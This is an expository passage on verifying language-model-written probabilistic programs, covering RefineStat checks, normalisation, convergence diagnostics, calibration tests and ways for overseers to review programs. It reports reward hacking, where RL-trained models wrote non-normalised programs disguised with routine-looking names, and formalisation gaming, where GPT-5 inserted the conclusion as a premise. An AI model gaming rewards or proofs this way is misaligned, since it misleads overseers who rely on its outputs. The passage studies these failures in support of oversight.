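A distribution has rules of its own. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, for instance, and a standard deviation must be positive. Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025), in *RefineStat*, describe a system that enforces such rules while a language model is still writing. After each statement, RefineStat checks that:

- the statement follows the grammar of the language;
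- the distribution exists in the library;
- the names of its parameters are ones the library accepts;
- every variable it mentions already has a definition;
- the parameter values are in the legal range;
- the values have the right types.

If a check fails, RefineStat discards the faulty code and has the language model write it again. The checks typically catch errors such as `ExtNormal`, a distribution that doesn't exist, and `sd`, an outdated PyMC name for the parameter now called `sigma`.

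Kanda and colleagues tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five standard statistical datasets. Without help, 10 or 11% of the models' PyMC programs ran. The share rose to 21% when software enforced only the grammar, and to 45 to 50% with RefineStat. The check on parameter names helped most, and removing it lowered the share from 50% to 35.5%. The full system, which also tests the inference, used an average of 1.9 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

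Half of the programs still failed, some because their arithmetic produced infinite or undefined values and some because the language model kept generating code that RefineStat had already rejected. Stronger language models make fewer of these mistakes, so they benefit less from such checks.

A program can pass all six checks and still have the wrong meaning. In PyMC, `sigma` is a standard deviation, but a language model may supply the variance, which passes the checks because it is also positive. In a tug-of-war program where strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, this mistake would raise the standard deviation to 20 squared, or 400, and give 45% of athletes a negative strength. Simulating a few athletes without any observations would expose the mistake immediately.

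It is harder to check that a program uses each observation as intended. For a dataset on peregrine falcons with two columns of counts, C and N, RefineStat produced one program that treated C as the observed outcome and another that treated N as the outcome and used C to predict it. Kanda and colleagues present this as flexible exploration of models, but the second program would not give someone a model of C if they wanted one. RefineStat also picks the program with the best predictive score, but scores for predicting different quantities aren't comparable.

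A single missing character can cause a similar error in Kay's program. `condition(wins)` is as legal as `condition(!wins)`, but it gives a probability of 0.75 that Kay is strong instead of 0.23. No check of the probability model or the inference engine will catch this, because the program correctly models a player who won. An overseer can automate a partial test by specifying in advance that a loss should make strength less likely. Software then compares the probability that Kay is strong with and without the condition and flags any increase.

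### Do the probabilities add up to one?

A proper probability model divides a total probability of one among all the data that could have occurred. Statisticians call this normalisation. For discrete data y, the requirement is

Σ p(y) = 1, summed over every possible y

and for continuous data an integral replaces the sum. Kay's program gives a loss a probability of 0.48 and a win 0.52, which add up to one. For two matches, it gives two wins 0.338, two losses 0.298, and each of the two mixed results 0.182, and these also add up to one. A program with its own table of results might instead give a win 0.5, a draw 0.3 and a loss 0.3. Each number is legal, but the total is 1.1.

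Normalisation matters most when someone compares programs by the probability they assign to the observed data. The comparison is fair because a normalised program can raise the probability of one result only by lowering the probability of others. A program that breaks this rule can score higher without describing the data any better.

Karwowski and colleagues showed that training can produce such programs. They trained Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a program reported for three yes-or-no results. Three yes-or-no results have eight possible combinations, so the researchers could estimate all eight probabilities and add them up. They flagged any program whose total differed from one by more than about 5%, a margin that allowed for sampling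 error.

Both training runs produced such programs within five steps, when one of the eight programs checked in each run failed. The highest failure rate in any later check was 20%, although each check covered only five to ten programs. Across both runs, 106 of about 34,600 valid programs reported a probability above 1, which is impossible for a proper model of this data. In some of these programs, the variable names made the offending code look like routine statistical practice, so a reader who relied on the names could have missed it. A separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and a regression problem also produced such programs, but the model never learned to write them consistently.

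### A language that rules the problem out

Adding up the probabilities of all possible data soon becomes impractical, since twenty yes-or-no results have more than a million combinations. Karwowski and colleagues therefore defined a safe fragment, a restricted part of a small probabilistic language, and proved that every program in it is normalised, whatever the values of its parameters. They proved this first for the smallest permitted pieces of code, then proved that every permitted way of combining them keeps the total at one. A checker only has to confirm that a program follows the fragment's rules, which requires no inference.

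The theorem applies to an idealised language with exact real numbers, no recursion and no higher-order functions (functions that take other functions as inputs). Kay's ten-line program could be rewritten to fit, but the versions with `mem` could not, because `mem` takes a function as its input. The theorem also doesn't cover rounding or numbers too large for the computer to represent. A normalised model can still be absurd, such as one that gives every player a 99% chance of winning every match.

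The researchers built two checkers for real languages. SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model before inference. In a selected test set, it rejected all 20 high-scoring faulty programs and accepted the one honest program, though one example is too few to show much about false alarms. In a larger set of 37,339 valid programs, it rejected all 116 that had reported a probability above 1. But it can't give a complete guarantee, because Python lets a program alter its own objects while it runs.

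SafeStan, a prototype for the more restricted language Stan, comes closer to the theorem. To see how many existing models its restrictions exclude, the researchers had a language model try to adapt 1,163 published Stan models. 62% were compatible as they stood or after minor rewriting, and the researchers projected that two additions would raise this to 79.5%. A rejection by SafeStan doesn't prove that a model contains a mistake, because many of the incompatible models used improper priors, which don't add up to one but which statisticians often choose deliberately.

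During training, a lighter version of SafeStan penalised only eight of 4,800 programs, five of them only because of a word in a comment. When the researchers later added up the probabilities for samples of programs, they found 11 failures among 961 programs from six runs without a checker. They found none among 638 programs from three runs with either SafeStan or a language model as judge. At the unchecked rate, about seven of the 638 would have failed, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, though differences in run length could explain part of it.

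Commonsense pipelines mostly avoid this problem. The Model Synthesis Architecture doesn't train or select its programs by how probable they make the observations, so the language model isn't rewarded for breaking normalisation. A program made only of random draws and yes-or-no conditions is also normalised automatically, because each run produces exactly one outcome and the outcomes' shares add up to one.

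The risk is greater in systems that weight programs by likelihood, even without any training. Karwowski and colleagues' rule-based screen flagged 11 of the 1,400 programs from untrained models, or 0.8%. At that rate, a batch of 1,024 programs like Domke's would contain about eight suspect ones, and a single program with an inflated score could take nearly all the weight. Domke kept every program that compiled and allowed inference, while Bhide and colleagues also removed duplicates and checked that the data and outputs had the right dimensions. Neither filter tests normalisation, so it would be sensible to add such a test to any pipeline that weights programs by likelihood.

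### Exact answers and sampling error

A proper model still needs an engine that computes its posterior correctly. For a small program with only discrete choices, the engine can use enumeration, which has no sampling error. Twenty yes-or-no choices give only about a million combinations. Where enumeration is practical, an overseer can also run a sampling method and compare the answers. If they differ by more than the expected sampling error, at least one engine is faulty.

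The expected error of rejection sampling is easy to calculate because the kept runs are independent. Suppose the true answer is 0.23 and we want an estimate within 0.02 of it with 95% confidence. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the number of kept runs must be

n = (1.96 / 0.02)² × 0.23 × 0.77 ≈ 1,700

Halving the margin to 0.01 would take four times as many, about 6,800.

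The engine has to attempt far more runs than it keeps. On average, it needs n divided by the probability of the observations:

| Observations | Probability | Attempts for 1,700 kept runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kay loses | 0.48 | 3,500 |
| Kay pulls a muscle but wins | about 1 in 40 | 68,000 |
| A longer story | 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 million |
| A very detailed story | 1 in a million | 1.7 billion |

Detailed stories reach such low probabilities quickly. Ten independent facts that each have a 50% chance of being true have a joint probability of about 1 in 1,000. An invented number can also slow inference down. If the language model had set the chance of a pulled muscle at 0.005 instead of 0.05, the second row would require about 680,000 attempts.

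The Model Synthesis Architecture keeps 1,000 or 500 runs per program, which gives a margin of error of about 0.026 or 0.037, respectively, for a probability near 0.23. Pooling ten programs narrows the margin to about 0.01 even with 500 runs each, so sampling error is probably a smaller concern than the differences between the programs.

### Convergence diagnostics

MCMC, the random-walk method, can handle rare observations, but each step starts from the one before, so the samples aren't independent. It may also never reach part of the posterior. Statisticians therefore run several chains from different starting points and calculate convergence diagnostics.

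R-hat compares the spread of all the chains together with the average spread within each chain. If the chains have explored the same region, the two are nearly equal and R-hat is close to 1. Effective sample size estimates how many independent samples the chains are worth:

effective sample size = (number of chains × samples per chain) / autocorrelation time

The autocorrelation time is roughly the number of steps before the chain's state is nearly independent of its earlier state. Four chains of 1,000 samples with an autocorrelation time of 10 are as informative as 400 independent samples. For an answer of 0.23, this gives a margin of error of about 0.04. Reducing it to 0.02 would take chains about four times as long. Some samplers also count divergences, which are steps where their numerical approximation broke down.

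These diagnostics add little computation once the chains have run. RefineStat uses them in its second phase, which checks seven conditions, including an R-hat of at most 1.05, an effective sample size of at least 400 and zero divergences. If a program fails too many of these conditions, the language model rewrites the priors or the part that links the unknowns to the data, and the engine runs again.

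A good predictive score isn't enough on its own. On one simulated dataset, the program Llama 3 8B wrote without RefineStat scored much better than the one it wrote with RefineStat (−21.6 against −152.3). But the program written without RefineStat had an R-hat of 4.13, and its 4,000 samples were equivalent to only four independent ones, so its score was meaningless. Across the datasets, programs written with RefineStat usually matched or beat those written without it on the diagnostics.

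RefineStat accepts a program that passes five of the seven conditions, arguably too lenient a threshold. On the standard eight-schools data, its score with one model was −30.68, practically the same as the expert program's −30.70. But Kanda and colleagues report 102 divergences and an effective sample size of 219 for this result, so it failed two of the conditions meant to show whether the score can be trusted.

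Diagnostics can look perfect even when inference has failed. If a story has two very different explanations and every chain happens to start near the same one, the chains will produce similar samples and R-hat will be close to 1, although the engine has missed half of the posterior.

### Testing the engine on simulated cases

Simulation-based calibration tests an engine on cases in which the truth is known, because the program itself generated them. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, describe an improved version. For one unknown quantity, it works like this:

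1. Draw a true value from the prior, such as the strength of an athlete.
2. Simulate the observations that follow from it, such as match results.
3. Give only the observations to the inference engine and collect, say, 99 independent samples from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 samples are below the true value, and break any ties at random.
5. Repeat this many times. If the engine is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely.

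If an engine's posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls outside the range of the samples, which produces too many counts near 0 and 99. Earlier versions of the method failed for discrete unknowns, such as whether Kay is strong, but breaking ties at random extends it to them.

Earlier versions also couldn't detect an engine that ignores the observations and returns the prior. Suppose an engine always returns a probability of 0.5 that Kay is strong. Half of the simulated players are strong, and so are half of the engine's samples, so the counts are uniform. Modrák and colleagues solve this by also comparing quantities that depend on the observations, in particular how probable the observations are given each value. In about 76% of simulations, the player's true strength is the value that makes the result more probable, since winners are usually strong and losers usually weak. The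 faulty engine's samples match that value only 50% of the time, so the counts are no longer uniform.

The main drawback is computing time, because the engine has to compute a new posterior for each simulated case. If one posterior takes a minute, a thousand cases take nearly 17 hours on a single processor. That much time is reasonable for an engine or program template that people will use many times, but hard to justify for a program that answers one question about Kay.

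A failed test doesn't show whether the fault is in the code that simulates the cases, the code that the engine uses, or the engine itself. Because the method compares the two pieces of code, the test passes if a language model writes both and makes the same mistake in each. Modrák and colleagues also stress that the method can't detect a mismatch between the model and the process that produced the real data. They recommend comparing the model's predictions with that data as well, but this is seldom possible for an everyday story with three or four observations.

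## What a readable program does and does not show an overseer

A program can pass every mechanical check and still rest on assumptions that nobody should accept. People who favour program pipelines for oversight can reply that the assumptions are at least written down, where someone can examine them. Their argument is:

1. The inference engine computes the answer from the program.
2. A person can read the program.
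3. That person can tell whether its assumptions are right.

The argument that a person can check the reasoning behind an answer by reading the program depends on three claims. The first, that the answer comes from the program, is mostly true. The second is that people can read the program. They can read short ones, though probably less reliably than the argument needs. The third, that a reader can tell whether the program's assumptions are right, is the weakest.

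### Where the answer comes from

A language model's written reasoning may not be what led to its answer. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as that a Stanford professor favours one option, and look for cases where the model switches to it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. Researchers disagree about what this test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and points out that it can also mention a hint that had no influence.

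In a program pipeline, the professor's opinion can't affect the calculation unless it is in the code. Anyone can change the 0.2 for Kay's slackness, rerun the program and see exactly how that number affects the answer. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar pipeline for logic puzzles, claims that the pipeline's reasoning is faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, agrees that translating a problem into symbols avoids the faithfulness problem for structured tasks, but says this isn't feasible for open-ended reasoning. Model synthesis makes translation feasible for more situations, but the formulation then contains much more guesswork.

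The guarantee also fails if the language model gives the final answer. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), GPT-5 had to translate a puzzle into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and then prove the conclusion. The premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 couldn't connect the two, so it added the conclusion as an extra premise, "proved" it and then answered "uncertain". The answer was sensible, but it didn't come from the proof. A pipeline should therefore copy the engine's number straight to the user. If developers train a model on the programs' answers and then stop running programs, as Zhang and colleagues did, the guarantee's first premise no longer applies.

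### What the code doesn't record

A hint can still influence the language model while it writes the program. Suppose the prompt mentions that Kay's coach thinks highly of Kay. The language model might then give Kay a 0.7 chance of being strong and a 0.5 chance of being slack, instead of 0.5 and 0.2. After the loss, the program would return 0.54 instead of 0.23. Both inputs would look reasonable to a reader, who could not tell from the program that the coach's opinion had affected them.

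The Model Synthesis Architecture translates the questions first, so the language model already has them when it sets the numbers. It could therefore fit the numbers to a conclusion, though nobody has shown that it does.

The closest evidence comes from logic. On the medal puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 noted in its written reasoning that reading the premise as a statement about the Olympics "would make the theorem trivial". It used that reading anyway, which made the premise and the conclusion the same formula, so the proof was valid. However, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming of this kind when GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premises and the proof together. They gave the models 303 problems and told them which answer to prove. When that answer was wrong, the models usually reported failure.

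This is reassuring for logic puzzles but less so for programs about everyday life. A puzzle's text states its premises, so proving a wrong answer usually requires misstating one of them. The numbers in Kay's program don't come from any text, so a writer can choose ones that lead to either conclusion without misstating anything. An overseer can test for this by asking for the most reasonable program in which Kay is probably strong and the most reasonable one in which Kay is probably weak. If both look acceptable, the original program is little evidence either way.

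The reason for an assumption matters only when the reader can't check whether the assumption is right. For example, a reader who can't check that an injured shoulder reduces strength to 0.7 has to trust that this number was an honest guess.

### Comments, names and missing braces

Kay's ten-line program is easy to read with a little practice. The synthesised program about Kay's shoulder is much longer and has ten named functions. The plain-language comments above the functions make it much easier to follow, but the inference engine ignores them, so they can be wrong without affecting the answer.

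The architecture's designers found such errors by reading the code, including the programs mentioned earlier that don't average a team's speed although their accounts describe doing so. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* treats this as a fairly minor fault. If the program sums the speeds instead, it still picks the same winner whenever the teams are the same size, but it doubles the winning margin for teams of two, which someone who read only the comment wouldn't expect.

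Function and variable names can mislead too. Three names in the published programs deserve a second look:

- `intrinsic_strength_variance` is the second input to WebPPL's `gaussian` function, which expects a standard deviation. If the value were 100, a reader who trusted the name would expect a standard deviation of 10, and the engine would use 100.
- `who_would_win_by_how_much` sounds like a winning margin. In the account for the shoulder story, it is the likelihood that one team beats the other. In a biathlon account, the same name refers to the difference in scores. A team that is certain to win by a few centimetres would have a very high likelihood but a tiny margin.
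- `any_previous_time_inclusive` looks for earlier injuries. The comment above it mentions only previous matches, but "inclusive" suggests that the current match counts as well. If it does, Kay was already pulling at 70% of normal strength when beating Avery, which makes the win more impressive. With strengths that have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and with equal effort, the win would raise Kay's expected strength to about 64 instead of 61.

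Another published excerpt, from a canoe-racing program, contains a fault that is even easier to miss. The program gets an athlete's strength with `intrinsic_strength({athlete: athlete})` in one place and `intrinsic_strength(athlete)` in another. Because `mem` treats these as different inputs, the two calls would draw unrelated strengths for the same athlete. The second call determines effort, so effort would not depend on the athlete's real strength, contrary to the comment that stronger athletes tend to try harder. The excerpt is abridged, and the braces may be missing only in print.

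If the program really is missing a pair of braces, the fault could reverse a conclusion about Kay. In the earlier calculation, the program's slackness rates were 0.05 for strong players and 0.8 for weak ones, so a report of slackness was further evidence that Kay is weak. If slackness instead depends on an unrelated draw, its rate is about 0.43 for everyone, and the same report raises the probability that Kay is strong from 0.31 to 0.44, because slackness helps explain Kay's poor performance.

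### How well people read formal models

There seems to be no published study of people looking for wrong assumptions in probabilistic programs about everyday situations, whether a person or a language model wrote the programs. Studies of related tasks are not encouraging.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check capture-the-flag rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. For each set of rules, participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey them. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. They tended to approve the rules, so they did well on rules that guaranteed a win and badly on rules that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

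Some participants saw the rules as formulas, and others saw them as indented English text or a decision tree, but the format made no significant difference. Plain-language comments may therefore not solve the problem, though a short program about Kay is probably easier to understand than rules about every possible plan in a game. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal rules were easy to interpret, and found that none had tested this on people other than their authors.

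Training helps somewhat. In the capture-the-flag study, people who knew formal methods did better, but the correlation was weak. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found misconceptions about a similar notation even among trained people. Siu and colleagues point out, however, that those participants were fairly good at translating formulas into English, which is similar to what an overseer has to do when reading code.

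The closest study of probabilistic programs is *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging* (Nussbaumer, Böck and Cito, 2025), in which eighteen people with experience of such programs looked for planted faults in three PyMC programs. In the two harder programs, they solved about 6% of the faults with their usual tools, and 69% and 75% with a new debugger that displayed warnings while the program ran. Everyone did their first task without the debugger, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Most of the faults were inference problems that software can detect, such as a badly chosen step size. The debugger would not warn that 0.2 is a poor estimate of how often Kay is slack.

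Taka, Stein and Williamson (2022), in *Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?*, tested plots instead of code. They showed 26 people, who did not need to know statistics, either interactive or static plots of models and asked which variables were related and how. Both groups were right more often than not on most questions but did poorly on a model with an unfamiliar structure. The interactive group did better on some of the harder questions, but on one question it was more confident than the static group and no more accurate. A display that makes a program feel clear may increase trust more than understanding.

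### When most of the content is in the premises

A mathematician who checks a long proof mainly worries about the steps. The premises are usually few and familiar, so once software such as Lean has checked every step, there is little left to dispute. In Kay's program, the steps are a few multiplications, additions and a division, which nobody would dispute. People could dispute the six numbers, the simplifying assumptions and everything the program leaves out, and checking the calculation doesn't settle any of these.

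Writing the assumptions down still helps people settle disagreements. Two readers who disagree about Kay may find that they differ only in how many players in Kay's league they assume are strong, and then they know which fact to look up.

A reader can compare the reported results with the story, and can confirm from ordinary experience that a sore shoulder makes pulling harder. But few people know whether the right factor is 0.7 or 0.85, and they can't learn this by reading the program carefully. The bias towards approval suggests that many readers would accept either number.

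Experienced modellers can check a program more easily when they have data. In *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote probabilistic programs from neutral descriptions. Of the programs that ran, 15% to 47% were statistically wrong, for instance because they assumed a bell curve for data with many extreme values. Unit tests, which check small parts of a program, caught none of these faults. Checking whether the programs' probabilities were calibrated led to significantly better repairs than having a language model review the code. An everyday story has no dataset for such a check, so the overseer has to rely on the weaker method of having someone read the program.

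Xu and colleagues also found that a language model repaired its faulty programs less well when told they had passed the unit tests than when told nothing. Seeing a list of passed mechanical checks may similarly make an overseer complacent.

### Ways to review a program

An overseer can query the program with specific questions instead of reading it from top to bottom. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) distinguishes verification, which means checking whether the software was built right, from validation, which means checking whether the right software was built. Validation requires human judgment, so it can't be fully automated, but a good procedure can make the judgments smaller and easier.

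An overseer can check the program by writing, next to each sentence of the story, the line of code that represents it. Any sentence with no matching line is information the program lost, and any leftover line is an assumption the language model added. This is easiest in the system of Wong and colleagues, where most sentences become a single condition or query. The check would immediately catch the mistranslation in their example, where a blue ball becomes a red cube.

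In a synthesised program, however, most lines have no matching sentence, so the overseer has many additions to judge. A line can also appear to match a sentence when it doesn't. In one of Kim and colleagues' puzzles, the conclusion was about a design by Max, but DeepSeek-R1 translated it as a design that Max adores. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed the translation and missed the change. The overseer therefore has to check each function's definition as well as compare its name with the sentence.

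The language model could write the functions and their numbers from a description of the sport before it is given the results and the questions. Software could flag any number that changed afterwards. Domke's system already hides the data values from the language model while it writes.

Kim and colleagues tested a similar separation. A model first wrote the premises and the statement to prove, then received them back with an instruction to write the proof without changing them. GPT-5 nevertheless added premises in 107 of 909 attempts, and in more than half of those, it added the conclusion itself. These additions were easy to catch by comparing the two versions. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed anything at the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the first, which the comparison couldn't detect.

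Hiding the question also makes it harder to choose relevant variables. A program written without the question may leave out effort even when the question is about effort. A reasonable compromise is to reveal the kind of question, such as one about an athlete's strength, but hide the names and the results. This prevents the language model from favouring Kay in particular, though it could still favour losing players in general.

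An overseer can test the program by changing one fact in the story, writing down which way the answer should move, and then running the program. For instance, if Kay wins instead of losing, the probability that Kay is strong should rise. A coach with no knowledge of programming could do this. The prediction has to come first because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards.

To reveal a fault, the edit must also affect the faulty part of the program. Suppose two rowers with a speed of 60 each race two rowers with a speed of 55 each. If a third rower with a speed of 30 joins the faster team, its average drops to 50 and it should lose. A program that adds the speeds instead of averaging them gives that team 150 against 110, so it wins by more than before. Changing who won an earlier race between teams of equal size might never reveal this fault.

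Checking the direction of an effect is also a weak test of whether its size is right. If the language model had written 0.3 instead of 0.7 for an injured shoulder, every prediction that an injury makes an athlete weaker would still hold. The overseer could ask for a rough size as well, such as whether an injured average athlete should still beat one opponent in five. The language model must also leave the rest of the code unchanged, since a rewritten program may contain other changes.

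**Have a second model write the program anew.** Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested this idea on 96 documents that list who may join a clinical trial. One language model turned the numerical requirements, such as age limits, into a formal rule. Another wrote code from the same text without seeing the first model's thresholds, and software checked whether the two always agreed. These are the results for the documents where a comparison was possible:

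| First model / second model | Agreed | One missed something | Contradicted each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini / GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 nano / GPT-4.1 mini | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini / GPT-4.1 nano | 14% | 62% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 luna / GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 23% | 43% |

Even two copies of the same model disagreed on about four documents in ten. The requirements had explicit thresholds, so there might be more disagreement over injured shoulders. But a single difference counted as disagreement on the whole document. If a document had five requirements and the models agreed on each with 90% probability, they would agree on the whole document only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). One model was also instructed to stay close to the wording and the other to interpret what the doctors intended, so some of the disagreement came from the instructions.

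Agreement between models can also be misleading. In one case, the second model's code called the first model's rule, so the two were bound to agree. In an earlier version of the test, Maji gave both models the same list of facts extracted from the text, and they agreed on 50 of 52 documents. For the same reason, a second model that reviews Kay's program should start from the original story, because otherwise it will miss whatever the first model's background account left out. Even when both models start from the story, they tend to make the same errors in their numbers, so similar answers add little assurance.

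Disagreement between the programs is more useful to an overseer. If an injury weakens Kay during the match where it happened in one program, but only in later matches in the other, the overseer can check the commentator's sentence, which limits the effect to the time after the injury. If the programs differ on whether strong athletes try harder, the story may not show which assumption is right, and a person has to choose one or report both answers.
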